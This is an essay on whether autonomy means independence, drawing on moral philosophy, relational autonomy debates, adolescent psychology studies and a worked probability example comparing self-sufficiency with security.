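# Autonomy, dependence and independence: what definitions of an autonomous agent assume

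## What does autonomy mean, and why does it seem to be independence?

Autonomy is self-government. Its opposite is heteronomy, government by something other than oneself. The word "autonomy" joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and the Greeks first used it for cities that lived under their own laws rather than another city's. People have since applied it to provinces that want their own parliament, patients who choose their own treatment, living cells and machines. Each of these is an agent, or at least someone treats it as one. An agent acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it, including other agents.

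In everyday speech, an autonomous agent is mostly one that doesn't depend on others, such as a daughter who has moved out and pays her own rent, or a country that grows its own grain. Many formal definitions start from the same idea. But this idea combines needing nothing from outside, being safe from disruption, choosing one's own course and being free of another's power, and these don't obviously belong together. Strictly, an agent is dependent when it needs something that another agent or the environment supplies in order to reach a goal. Does self-government require the absence of dependence in this sense, or only the absence of something that often accompanies it?

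### Ruling oneself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) identifies two components of self-rule: independence from others' manipulation in one's deliberation and choice, and the capacity to rule oneself. Either can fail without the other. A king whose courtiers feed him forged reports may reason well and still carry out their plan, while a man delirious with fever can't govern himself even though no one is manipulating him. The entry treats the capacity as the core of the concept, because a full account of it would already include freedom from outside manipulation.

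Philosophers usually offer two families of conditions for this capacity. Competency conditions concern how well a person's mind works, and include rational thought, self-control, and freedom from debilitating pathology and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values she acts on are her own. Someone who plans brilliantly to fulfill wishes that a cult leader planted in her is competent, but most people would hesitate to say that she runs her own life.

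Authenticity has been much the harder of the two to define. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began the contemporary debate in the 1970s by proposing a hierarchy of desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as the wish that the craving would go away. Roughly, an agent acts autonomously when she wants to be moved by the desire behind her action.

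One objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls the problem of manipulation, is that a hypnotist could install the second-order desire too, and the victim would still pass Frankfurt's test. John Christman responded by adding a condition about history, so that how a person came to have a desire counts as well as her present attitude to it. Another objection is that the second-order desire's authority is unexplained. If it depends on endorsement by a third-order desire, the series never ends; if it doesn't, something else must explain why the second-order desire is special. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop at a commitment the agent makes without reservation, when she sees no reason to go on deliberating. That seems right as a description of how people make up their minds, but it doesn't solve the problem of manipulation, because the hypnotist could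 presumably install a wholehearted commitment too. So a condition that looked purely internal has to be supplemented with one about outside influence, which is one good reason to think that independence matters.

Autonomy also differs from freedom of action. Freedom concerns the ability to act: the absence of constraints and, on some conceptions, enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns the desires that move a person in the first place. A prisoner who has thought hard about her convictions and refuses to recant is unfree and may well be autonomous. A hypnotised man strolling through a park has every gate open to him and isn't autonomous. (Usage is not tidy here. Some philosophers have a notion of "positive freedom" that comes to much the same as what others call autonomy.)

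Philosophers distinguish global autonomy, which covers a person's life as a whole, from local autonomy, which covers one part of it. The standard example of someone who has the first but lacks the second is an addicted smoker who runs her career, friendships and money but can't give up cigarettes. A further distinction is between basic and ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of a responsible person who can speak for herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account must grant it to most adults, leaving aside those with debilitating illnesses or under oppressive conditions. Ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody reaches. Most adults rely on thousands of strangers for food, clothing and medical care, so if basic autonomy meant needing nothing from anyone, almost nobody would have it. If the everyday idea of autonomy demands that much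 independence, it can only describe the ideal.

### Autonomous from what, and in what respect?

The claim that something is autonomous is too incomplete to check. A fuller version is "A is autonomous from B with respect to C", where A is the agent, B is whatever might govern or supply it, and C is the decision, activity or goal at issue.

Suppose the law lets a central bank set interest rates but leaves the inflation target to the finance ministry. The bank is then autonomous from the ministry with respect to rates but not with respect to the target. Suppose also that the governor quietly takes instructions on rates from a foreign creditor. The bank is still autonomous from the ministry with respect to rates, but not from the creditor. Two journalists could agree on all these facts and still believe they disagreed, because one wrote "the bank is autonomous" and the other wrote "the bank is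 not autonomous." Both statements leave out whom the bank is or isn't autonomous from, which hides the creditor's role. They also leave out in what respect, which hides the difference between rates and the target.

Researchers who build software agents arrived at the same form for practical reasons. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is relational, and he treated autonomy from the environment's stimuli separately from autonomy from other agents. Within autonomy from other agents, he distinguished executive autonomy, roughly a say over means, from motivational autonomy, roughly a say over goals. The central bank has executive but not motivational autonomy. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) made C more precise by splitting it into a resource the agent needs and a goal it wants to achieve. For that resource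 and goal, the agent is either autonomous from the others or dependent on them.

Castelfranchi and Falcone use "dependent" as the opposite of "autonomous", which turns the everyday intuition into a definition. But the three-place form doesn't require this. B could be a commander rather than a supplier, and C could be a judgment rather than a need. The habit of treating B as a supplier and C as a need is much older than computer science.

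### Needing nothing and obeying no one

The Greek word for self-sufficiency is *autarkeia*, and *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle* (Brown, 2022) collects the main texts on it. In one of the earliest, the philosopher-poet Xenophanes is reported to have held that it is unholy for any god to have a ruler, and that no god needs anything. The report puts these claims side by side, as if having no master and having no needs were one perfection. Xenophon's Socrates makes the link practical. He takes no fees for teaching, so he can accept or turn away whichever pupils he likes. His giving up an income for this discretion is one of the clearest examples of why people want to be independent.

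Aristotle uses two standards of self-sufficiency in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In Book I he requires that happiness be self-sufficient for someone with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, rather than for a solitary person, since human beings are born for citizenship. What is self-sufficient makes life desirable and lacking in nothing, so a life full of other people can meet the standard. In Book X, where he ranks activities, the standard is how little an activity requires beyond the necessities of life. The just man needs people to treat justly, the generous man needs money to give away, and the brave man needs power. The philosopher needs food and shelter like anyone else, but once he has them he can contemplate alone. Aristotle concedes that he might do it better with colleagues, but still considers him the most self-sufficient.

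Brown calls the first gloss broad and the second narrow, and presents the pair as a puzzle. Gasser-Wingate's *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation* instead defends a single account for both books, on which self-sufficiency is independence from external contributors to one's activity. On either reading, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that Aristotle's best human being does not depend on others for happiness, fits Book X much better than Book I.

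It fits the *Politics* even less well. There the self-sufficient unit is the city, which lacks nothing, and the individual is a part of it. Anyone who doesn't need the community is "either a beast or a god". In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle considers the argument that the happiest person, being nearest to a god, will hardly need friends. He rejects the comparison because a god is his own well-being, whereas human well-being involves something other than oneself. So Aristotle, the philosopher people most often cite for the ideal of self-sufficiency, also warned against using a being without needs as the model for a being that has them.

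*Autarkeia* concerns needs, not rule. Jean-Jacques Rousseau connected the two in 1762, writing on education. He argued, roughly, that a person whose desires exceed his strength needs other people's help, and must keep them willing to give it, so he ends up doing what they want. This holds for masters as well as servants. A ruler who governs through public opinion must follow that opinion, and in practice he is subject to his ministers, who are subject to their clerks. Only the man who needs nobody else's help follows his own will, and the truly free man wants only what he is able to do. Rousseau's choice of *Robinson Crusoe* as his imaginary pupil's first book fits this argument.

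But Rousseau didn't condemn all dependence. He thought that dependence on things comes from nature and does no harm to freedom. A shipwrecked man, for example, depends on rain but is nobody's servant. Dependence on people, in his view, comes from society and corrupts master and slave alike. His political remedy was to put law in the place of individual people's will and make it as inflexible as nature, so that dependence on people would become dependence on things again. A citizen under such laws needs as much as before but no longer has to watch a particular person's mood. Rousseau even wanted the young child to be dependent without having to obey, which makes sense only if dependence and subjection are different. He seems to have understood this difference better than his praise of Crusoe suggests.

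Immanuel Kant treated autonomy as a property of the will. For him a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law that it acts on, and heteronomous when the law comes from elsewhere, such as a ruler, a pastor or social custom. He described enlightenment as using one's own understanding "without direction from another". He also counted a person's own inclinations, feelings and habits as outside sources. A law that doesn't depend on anyone's particular desires or circumstances has to hold for every rational being, and that is how he got from self-given law to the demand to act only on principles that one could will as universal law. Kant demanded extreme independence for the principle of the will, but he didn't require people to provide for themselves. A hermit who grows all his own food and does whatever he feels like is heteronomous, while a pauper who lives on alms and keeps a promise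 because he sees that he must is autonomous.

Aristotle, Rousseau and Kant therefore fill in B and C quite differently, and a reader who keeps only the word "independence" can take them for one tradition. By the time the psychologists Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers wrote about autonomy in the twentieth century, B and C were mostly left unspecified. Maslow and Rogers held that the most developed person is the most autonomous, and they explicitly associated autonomy with not depending on others.

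### From control to dependence

Tradition is probably not the main reason why the idea convinces people, though. Examples do that work. Ask someone for a thing that plainly lacks autonomy, and the answers will be something like a puppet, an infant, an addict, or a bank clerk with a gun at his head. (Philosophers' own favourites are addiction and brainwashing.) The puppet hangs from strings, the infant can't survive an afternoon alone, the addict needs the next dose, and the clerk needs the robber not to shoot. From these cases people draw, usually without spelling it out, an argument like this:

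1. Each of these lacks autonomy because something else controls what it does.
2. The control works through something on which the agent depends.
3. So dependence is what removes autonomy, and an autonomous agent is an independent one.

Write Control(B, A) for "B controls A" and Dep(A, B) for "A depends on B". At most, the second step establishes

Control(B, A) ⇒ Dep(A, B),

which is equivalent to

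not Dep(A, B) ⇒ not Control(B, A).

An agent that didn't depend on B in any way would be safe from B's control. This is why Socrates was sensible to refuse fees, since depending on the people who paid him would have given them a way to pressure him. But the conclusion requires the converse, Dep(A, B) ⇒ Control(B, A), which the four cases don't support. Dependence can be necessary for control without being sufficient, just as oxygen is necessary for fire but doesn't start one.

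Agents often depend on things that don't control them. Wheeler's *Autonomy* gives an example based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a person can control something, including themselves, without controlling all the forces that act on it. A footballer can use the wind to bend a free kick into the goal. He has no power over the wind, and the goal depends on it, but he controls the shot. The wind can't control him because it has no aims for him to serve. We can also depend on other people without being controlled by them. A commuter depends every morning on a train driver who has never heard of her and has no interest in where she goes next.

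The original cases mostly don't show that autonomy is independence. A diabetic needs insulin at least as badly as an addict needs heroin, and nobody infers that the diabetic has lost the power to govern herself. So the addict's problem can't just be that she needs a substance. It has more to do with how the craving relates to the rest of her mind, and here philosophers disagree. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) labels coherentist, an addict who would rather resist her irresistible urge fails to govern herself, while an addict who has no objection to it is autonomous, even though both are equally dependent on the drug. The second verdict may be hard to accept, but rejecting it takes an argument about reasons or reflection rather than about how much she needs.

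The infant is a poor test because it can't feed itself and also can't weigh one course of action against another. Even if a machine that never failed and never asked for anything cared for it, the infant would still not be governing its life, because it lacks competency. The clerk, by contrast, has a sound mind, and his wish to stay alive is fully his own, so his loss looks at least as much like a loss of freedom as a loss of autonomy.

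The second step, that control always works through dependence, is also false if dependence means needing something in order to reach a goal. The puppet has no goals. A hypnotist's victim may need nothing from the hypnotist, who only has to get access to her mind. The clerk needs the robber's restraint only in the sense in which everyone needs everyone else not to shoot them. To make the step true, "dependence" has to cover any outside influence. But then there are no autonomous agents, because everything anyone does is partly a response to circumstances she didn't choose. The argument seems convincing because people read "dependence" in this loose sense at step 2 and in the strict sense at step 3.

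Outside control doesn't necessarily undermine autonomy either. Wheeler notes that one can sometimes steer a self-controlling agent by arranging the external factors it will respond to, without weakening its claim to autonomy. A shopkeeper who cuts the price of umbrellas on a wet day can predict fairly well what passers-by will do, but they still decide for themselves. Agents also give up control on purpose, as tennis players do when they spin a racquet to settle who serves first.

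All this suggests that the everyday view explains autonomy and independence in the wrong order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, independence has no fixed meaning, and no necessary connection with self-government, until we know which kinds of independence self-rule requires. If that is right, we can't define autonomy as independence, because we would already need an account of autonomy to know which kinds of independence are relevant. Not everyone would agree. Joseph Raz lists independence as a separate condition of autonomy, alongside having adequate options. Others hold that power over someone takes something away from that person even if its holder never uses it. They call being under such power domination.

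The main theories of personal autonomy each imply a different list of things an agent must be independent of. Coherentists require that a motive fit the agent's own standpoint, for instance her plans or her higher-order desires, wherever that standpoint came from, so they require no independence from the past. A second group requires that she be able to recognise and act on a wide enough range of reasons, so she must be free of whatever blinds her to them. A third requires that she be able to examine her motives in the light of her other beliefs and desires, which rules out a schooling that destroys her ability to question anything. Incompatibilists come nearest to taking independence at face value, though even they allow an autonomous person to depend on others for goods such as bread. They hold that any cause which determines her motives and lies outside her control undermines her autonomy,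 so an ordinary upbringing that fixed her motives would undermine it just as mind control does. This position is consistent, but if such causes determine everything people do, it denies autonomy to all the adults whom an account of basic autonomy was supposed to include.

Dworkin tried to specify which kind of independence autonomy requires. He held that critical reflection must have "procedural independence", which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* explains as freedom from manipulation, coercion, internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, and "unacceptable social conditioning". (Some of his critics also require substantive independence, meaning that others must not in fact constrain the person's desires and plans.) The word "unacceptable" is hard to define. Every child takes her language, her manners and most of her early beliefs from people on whom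 she depends completely, and no reasonable theory would treat all of that as a threat to her autonomy. But we need to know already what self-rule is to distinguish the conditioning that undermines it from the conditioning that makes it possible.

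## Can someone who depends on others govern themselves?

Everyone starts life dependent, so a theory of self-rule has to make room for dependence. Feminist philosophers have done much of the work on where it fits. Many of them were suspicious of autonomy at first, because they associated it with the self-made man who needs nobody, and they doubted that self-sufficiency was worth promoting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, they also worried that if being autonomous means giving up close relationships, women who value such relationships lose the social and political advantages of being considered autonomous.

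Later writers kept the concept of autonomy but rejected the ideal of the self-made man. Their accounts are called relational autonomy. In its weakest form, relational autonomy claims only that a person can govern herself while needing other people and caring about them. Few philosophers now dispute this, but they disagree about what role other people should play in an account of autonomy.

### Relationships as causes and as components

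On one view, the causal one, relationships help produce autonomy but aren't part of its definition. Parents, teachers and friends help a child develop the ability to reflect on what she wants, and cruel or neglectful ones can stunt it. The philosopher Annette Baier called persons "second persons" because each is the heir of other people who formed and cared for her. On the rival, constitutive view, some relationship or social condition is part of what autonomy is, so anyone who lacks it lacks autonomy, however well her mind works.

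Write K(A) for "A has the mental capacities that self-rule requires" and R(A) for "A stands in the right social conditions". Roughly, the causal view is

Aut(A) ⇔ K(A), where R(A) earlier in life helps to produce K(A),

and the constitutive view is

Aut(A) ⇔ K(A) and R(A).

Two women could have exactly the same beliefs, values and powers of reasoning, though only one lives under a law that requires a wife to get her husband's permission to take a job. On the causal view they are equally autonomous, because such a law affects autonomy only by changing how a woman thinks. Someone with this view can still call the law unjust and predict that years under it will wear down her capacity for self-rule. On a constitutive view, the law may take away her autonomy as soon as it comes into force, even if her thinking has not changed. Developmental psychology can support the causal claim, but no study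 of children could settle the constitutive one, which is about what counts as self-rule.

Constitutive theorists also disagree about R. Marina Oshana requires actual power over important choices about the direction of one's life. Susan Brison requires a wide enough range of significant options. Andrea Westlund requires a disposition to answer other people's criticism of one's commitments, which a person could have while living alone. R need not involve other people. Joseph Raz imagines a woman on a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her day and night. She doesn't rely on anyone or take orders from anyone, but Raz denies that she is autonomous, because the animal leaves her so few options. If he is right, independence from other people isn't sufficient for autonomy, even if it is necessary.

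### A subordinate life, chosen on reflection

Dworkin's procedural independence concerns how a person forms and reviews her desires. Some of his critics add substantive independence, which concerns whether she lives under other people's authority. Usually a person has both or neither, since people who live under someone's orders often had little say in what they came to want. But someone could have only the first if she thought hard, with nobody manipulating her, and chose to live under another person's authority.

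Oshana's example is a woman living under the Taliban. She is not allowed to earn her own living. Her children's father has legal custody of them, and she has no say in their schooling. She can travel only with a male relative and with permission from a male relative or a religious elder. If she disobeys, she can expect swift and harsh punishment. Suppose she has considered all this and embraces it as a religious life.

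Marilyn Friedman, John Christman and Gerald Dworkin put no condition on the content of her choice, so for them she can be autonomous. Friedman asks whether the woman's life reflects what she cares about most deeply. She accepts that coercive surroundings make reflection less reliable, but thinks it is still possible, and notes that someone may rank her own future autonomy below other things. Friedman still considers the woman less autonomous than one who rejects such norms. Christman, in his later work, asks whether the woman would feel alienated from her desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. These verdicts seem right for some real people. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion. They know that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on the community's men, but they also value the standing it gives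 them, so it would be implausible to insist that they can't have thought about it.

Paul Benson objects that tests like these can't detect some deeply absorbed norms. His example is an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on it. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. She probably wouldn't have resisted if she had watched herself absorbing it, so she would probably pass an earlier version of Christman's test, which required only that. Benson later proposed that an autonomous agent must also regard herself as competent to answer for what she does. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician she trusts, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She can reason as well as before, but she has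 stopped trusting herself, and Benson thinks she has lost her autonomy.

Natalie Stoljar uses Benson's own example of the student to object to this proposal. The student may be confident that the fashion industry's standards apply to her and able to justify her spending by them. Stoljar looks instead at the content of the norms and argues that a preference based on false and oppressive ones isn't autonomous, however sure of it the person is.

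Oshana says that a wife who defers to her husband in everything lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". This judgment doesn't require anything to be wrong with the wife's mind. By contrast, a mentally competent prisoner who is released but would rather go back to prison is autonomous on Oshana's account, because his preference doesn't put anyone in charge of him.

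Critics reply that substantive conditions build a preferred way of life into the concept of autonomy. Christman argues that only an egalitarian society could satisfy Oshana's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy includes a broader version of the objection: if a person who freely and rationally enters a life under others' authority can't be autonomous, the term covers only lives that are acceptable under a particular theory. This is a more serious problem for Stoljar, who judges the norms themselves, than for Oshana, who accepts any desires as long as the person has the power to do otherwise. But Oshana does exclude lives spent under command, so a monk could fairly raise the same objection to her account. Defenders of substantive conditions reply that a purely procedural account doesn't explain why people value autonomy. They add that a thin set of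 values that reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept is compatible with a liberal state.

Part of the dispute disappears once we specify B and C in "A is autonomous from B with respect to C". The woman may be autonomous from her family and teachers with respect to the decision to live this way, but she isn't autonomous from her male relatives with respect to where she goes on a given day. Friedman and Oshana could accept both statements. Catriona Mackenzie similarly treats the skills of self-government, the opportunities to use them and the authority to speak for oneself as separate dimensions of autonomy.

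They would still disagree about what follows. Philosophers often treat autonomy as a barrier to paternalism, so denying that a woman is autonomous sounds like permission to overrule her. Westlund, among others, finds the denial disrespectful when the woman has endorsed her situation. Some defenders of relational accounts answer that the denial alone implies no disrespect. This seems right, because one can say that a woman doesn't control her own life and conclude that her relatives should stop controlling it, rather than that someone else should take over. But these defenders must then accept that autonomy isn't the only thing that protects people from paternalism, since people who aren't autonomous can still be entitled to have others respect their decisions.

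### Endorsement and reliance in psychology

Psychologists ran into the same ambiguity when they studied whether autonomy is good for people. Of two studies of Dutch adolescents, one linked "emotional autonomy" to physical complaints and depressed mood, while the other linked it to higher self-esteem and less depressed mood. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) conclude in *Autonomy in adolescence* that the two teams measured different things under the same name.

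Self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, separates autonomy from independence. It defines autonomy as volition, so a person acts autonomously when she endorses what she is doing, as opposed to acting under pressure from other people or her own guilt. Independence means not relying on others (Chirkov and Ryan, 2001). People can therefore rely on others or act independently, and do either one autonomously or under pressure. A girl can ask for her mother's advice because she values it or because she would feel guilty if she didn't. She can also decide alone because the matter is important to her, or because her parents have told her she is too old to keep asking.

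If endorsement is a universal human need, as the theory holds, it should go with well-being in societies that prize interdependence as well as in individualistic ones. Chirkov and colleagues tested this in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), with 559 people from South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They measured autonomy by how far people had made various cultural practices their own, and found that it went with well-being across the cultures and for both sexes. People had also internalised "horizontal" practices, which treat people as equals, more than "vertical" ones, which rank them. Endorsed subordination may therefore be less common than endorsed equality, though still possible. Fousiani, Van Petegem and colleagues (2014) found a comparable pattern in adolescents. Average scores differed by gender, country and age, but the associations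 between the measures didn't.

*On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning*, by Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues, separates the two notions most directly. In this study, 707 Belgian pupils aged 14 to 20 first indicated who decides about twenty matters, such as clothes, friends and smoking, on a scale from "my parents alone" to "I alone". They then wrote down the three matters on which they decided most independently and rated possible reasons for doing so. These reasons were personal ("because this is personally important to me"), related to guilt or self-worth ("because I would feel bad if I didn't"), or related to force ("because I am forced by others"). They did the same for the three matters on which they relied most on their parents.

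How independently pupils decided was only weakly related to their motives, with correlations from −.19 to .09. The team then used a statistical model to estimate how each variable related to three outcomes, holding the other predictors constant. A coefficient of .30 means, roughly, that pupils one standard deviation higher on the predictor were .30 standard deviations higher on the outcome. A dash means there was no significant relation.

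| Predictor | Well-being | Problem behaviour | Intimacy with a friend or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding independently | – | .33 | – |
| Independent for personal reasons | – | – | .30 |
| Independent because of outside pressure | −.26 | – | −.15 |
| Dependent for personal reasons | .29 | −.18 | – |
| Dependent because of guilt or self-worth | −.26 | – | – |
| Dependent because of outside pressure | – | .28 | – |

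Independence by itself was associated only with drinking and rule-breaking. Teenagers who willingly depended on their parents tended to have higher well-being and get into less trouble, which is hard to explain if autonomy is good for teenagers and means not relying on parents.

These effects look larger in the model than in the raw data. Dependence for personal reasons correlated only .13 with self-esteem, so it accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in pupils' self-esteem. The model's figure is higher partly because it corrects for measurement error and partly because it holds guilt constant, since pupils who relied on their parents out of conviction also tended to report guilt (r = .52). The scale also measures something narrower than dependence. A boy who decides everything himself but lives entirely on his parents' money gets the top score for independence. At the other end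 of the scale, "my parents alone" describes who is in charge rather than what the pupil needs. The study's measure of dependence is therefore closer to deference, and its results apply more to willingly letting someone else decide than to needing help.

The Ghent group's other studies mostly had similar results. In one, 224 Belgians aged about 23 reported whether they lived with their parents and why. Those who had moved out were more satisfied with their living situation (β = .23), and satisfaction in turn predicted well-being (β = .26). But once the model included whether people endorsed their situation, having moved out no longer made a significant difference. Moving out and endorsement were correlated (r = .39), so Beyers and colleagues warn against dismissing the living situation altogether, because having one's own home may make it easier to live as one chooses. In another study, which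 followed 309 adolescents from age 13 to 17, emotional independence from parents was linked to distress only in those who were already very independent at 13, so when people depend on their parents may matter as well as why.

*The Jingle–Jangle Fallacy in Adolescent Autonomy in the Family* (Van Petegem, Vansteenkiste and Beyers, 2012) tested whether common autonomy questionnaires measure one thing or two. Its factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many answers, found two dimensions, volition versus pressure and distance from parents versus closeness to them. Independent decision-making was moderately related to both. This is good evidence that a single "autonomy score" can mislead, but weaker evidence for these particular dimensions, because the researchers used Procrustes rotation, which turns the result towards a pattern they specify beforehand.

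Brooke Feeney studied a different outcome, independence itself. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), she tested whether people become less dependent when their partner accepts their dependence, for example by responding sensitively to signs of distress. Over two studies, she collected couples' own reports and watched them interact in the laboratory. She also varied the help a partner gave while the other person worked on a task alone, and followed couples for six months to see how independently they pursued their goals. Across all these methods, acceptance went with less dependence and more self-sufficiency. If so, relying on someone is not always a step away from independence.

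Only the part in which Feeney controlled the help gives direct evidence about cause, and it covers one laboratory task. The six-month follow-up shows which came first, but confident people may be easier to respond to sensitively. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022), which Feeney co-authored, applies her idea to attachment anxiety, but it isn't a replication because the outcome is different.

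Causation is harder to establish from the Belgian data. The pupils answered only once, so cause and effect could be reversed, since parents tend to take over decisions from a son who has started drinking. The pupils also rated both their own motives and their own well-being, and a teenager in a good mood may give more favourable answers to both. Van Petegem and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The 2024 review isn't an independent check, since its three authors also worked on the 2012 study.

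Self-report has another limitation, which a longer study with more informants wouldn't remove. The political theorist Jon Elster describes a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Someone whose preferences changed unconsciously in this way would sincerely tick "because this is personally important to me" on the questionnaire. The wife who defers in everything and Benson's student might do the same. Studies based on self-determination theory measure whether people endorse what they do now, which is close to Friedman's condition, but they don't measure Oshana's. High well-being among willing dependents doesn't show whether Friedman or Oshana is right, because people can be content without governing themselves. The studies do support the narrower claim that independence and endorsement are different variables, and that endorsement is the better predictor of well-being.

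### Control over one's assistance

Disabled activists drew a similar distinction for practical reasons. The independent living movement took shape in Berkeley, California, around 1970. One of its founders, Ed Roberts, had been paralysed by polio and needed help with almost every physical task. The activists defined independence as control over one's life, including who helps, when and how, rather than as doing things unaided. A common illustration in the movement compares two men. One spends two hours dressing himself and then has no energy left to go out. The other gets dressed in fifteen minutes with an assistant and goes to work. By the movement's definition, the second man is more independent, even though he relies on someone else.

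He differs from a resident of an institution who needs exactly the same help but gets up when the staff's rota allows. Both men depend on others to get dressed, but only the first is autonomous from his helpers in when he dresses and what he wears, because he chooses his assistants, instructs them and can dismiss them. Oshana would recognise his actual power over his affairs, and Friedman would recognise that he uses it for things he cares about, so the two sides agree on this case.

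Controlling one's own care doesn't solve every problem that comes with needing help. In *What is the problem of dependency?*, Van der Weele, Bredewold and colleagues (2020) studied care professionals in group homes for people with intellectual disabilities. For these professionals, dependency raised problems of self-determination, of parity between carer and resident, and of the resident's self-worth. The right to hire and dismiss assistants mainly addresses self-determination, and some residents couldn't exercise it without help. It also doesn't guarantee that the help will continue. If a public programme pays the assistant and the government cuts its budget, a man who directs his own care well may still lose his assistant.

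## How do security and self-sufficiency come apart?

An agent is self-sufficient when it can meet its needs from its own abilities and resources, and secure when its needs are likely to keep being met despite accidents, shortages and hostile acts. A man who loses his assistant to a budget cut may reasonably wish that he could dress himself, but the wish mixes these two properties. Dressing himself would make him more self-sufficient without necessarily making him more secure. He would then rely on his own hands, and if he broke a wrist he might be worse off than someone with three assistants on call.

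People run the two properties together because suppliers can fail. That is true, but one's own resources can fail too.

### Four cases

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-sufficient** | A fortress with its own well and full granaries | A lone farmer with no reserves |
| **Not self-sufficient** | A trading city with many suppliers | A patient whose drug comes from a single factory |

Self-sufficiency doesn't guarantee security. A farmer who buys nothing and owes nothing could still starve after a hailstorm in August or a broken leg at harvest. A city that grows almost no food can be safer if it buys grain from a dozen ports, because a bad harvest in one region then raises the price of bread a little and nobody goes hungry. The everyday idea that independence brings safety does fit a fortress that needs nobody, and a patient who is at risk because he needs someone else's care. People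 who admire independence probably have the fortress in mind and forget the farmer. But the fortress is safe because of its walls and granaries, and the farmer is just as independent without them.

Where a case belongs in the table depends on which need and what length of time we consider. A fortress with two years' grain is self-sufficient in an eighteen-month siege but not a three-year one. The trading city may be secure in bread but insecure in water if all its water comes through one aqueduct. So "self-sufficient" and "secure" are incomplete in much the same way as "autonomous" is.

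### A farm against three suppliers

Some arithmetic makes the comparison more exact. Suppose a household's farm fails in 10% of years. The household could sell the farm and buy its food from three suppliers instead. Each supplier fails in 20% of years, so each is only half as reliable as the farm. But any one of them can feed the household, and their failures are independent of one another. The household then goes hungry only if all three fail in the same year:

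0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The household would go hungry in about ten years out of a hundred if it relied on the farm, and in about one if it relied on the suppliers. Giving up its self-sufficiency has made the household much more secure, even though each supplier is less reliable than the farm.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose all three suppliers use the same mountain road, and in some years a storm closes it. If the storm comes with probability *s*, and the suppliers otherwise fail as before, the chance that supply fails is

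*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.008.

If the storm comes in 5% of years, the chance of hunger in a given year is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%. The shared weakness makes hunger about seven times as likely as the 0.8% without it, but still less likely than the 10% with the farm. The two risks are equal when *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.008 = 0.10, which gives *s* = 0.092/0.992, or about 9.3%. If the storm is more likely than that, a household that cares only about how often it goes hungry should keep the farm.

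More suppliers would hardly help against the storm. The chance of failure can't fall below *s*, so going from three suppliers to ten would reduce it only from 5.8% to 5.0%. A second road would help much more. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to security unless we also know what could stop all of them at once.

The 9.3% threshold also assumes that the storm doesn't damage the farm. If it destroys the household's own crop as well, the farm fails with probability *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1, which is 14.5% when *s* is 5%. The suppliers are then safer, unless the storm comes every year and both options always fail. Self-sufficiency protects against events that hit the suppliers or the road but not the farm, such as a blockade, but does little against a drought across the whole region.

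The household could also keep the farm and store a year's food, which one good harvest can replace. It would then go hungry only after two bad harvests in a row. If harvests are independent, that happens in 1% of years, so a granary makes the farm nearly as secure as three independent suppliers. Alternatively, the household could use the suppliers as a backup to the farm. Even with the 5% storm, as long as it misses the farm, both sources fail in only about 0.6% of years (0.1 × 0.0576). Having suppliers as well doesn't make the household less self-sufficient, since self-sufficiency depends on whether it could manage without them. But it has to work the land and also earn enough to buy food in bad years, and losing that income would cut it off from all three suppliers at once, much as the storm does.

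### Well fed in a pit

Neither security nor self-sufficiency is autonomy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz used two imaginary people to show what an autonomous life requires, and they also help to distinguish security from self-sufficiency. One is a man trapped for life in a pit, with enough food to stay alive. He has choices, but they are trivial, such as whether to scratch the left or right side of his nose (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025, *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*). The other is a hunted woman on a desert island, who spends all her strength and intelligence on staying alive.

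The woman is like the lone farmer, because she provides for herself but may die before the day ends. The man is safer than most people. He is like the fortress if the food in the pit counts as his own, and like the trading city if it doesn't. Raz holds that neither the woman nor the man is autonomous.

Raz explains the two cases by the options each person has. Holtzapffel (2020), in *The Place of Autonomy in Joseph Raz's Liberal perfectionism*, sets out Raz's three conditions for an autonomous life: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. An adequate range must include short-term, long-term and intermediate choices. The man can make only trivial choices about the next few minutes. The woman's choices are momentous, but they all serve the same end. Both meet the independence condition, which requires that a person's will not be subject to somebody else's,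 because there is nobody else in the pit or on the island.

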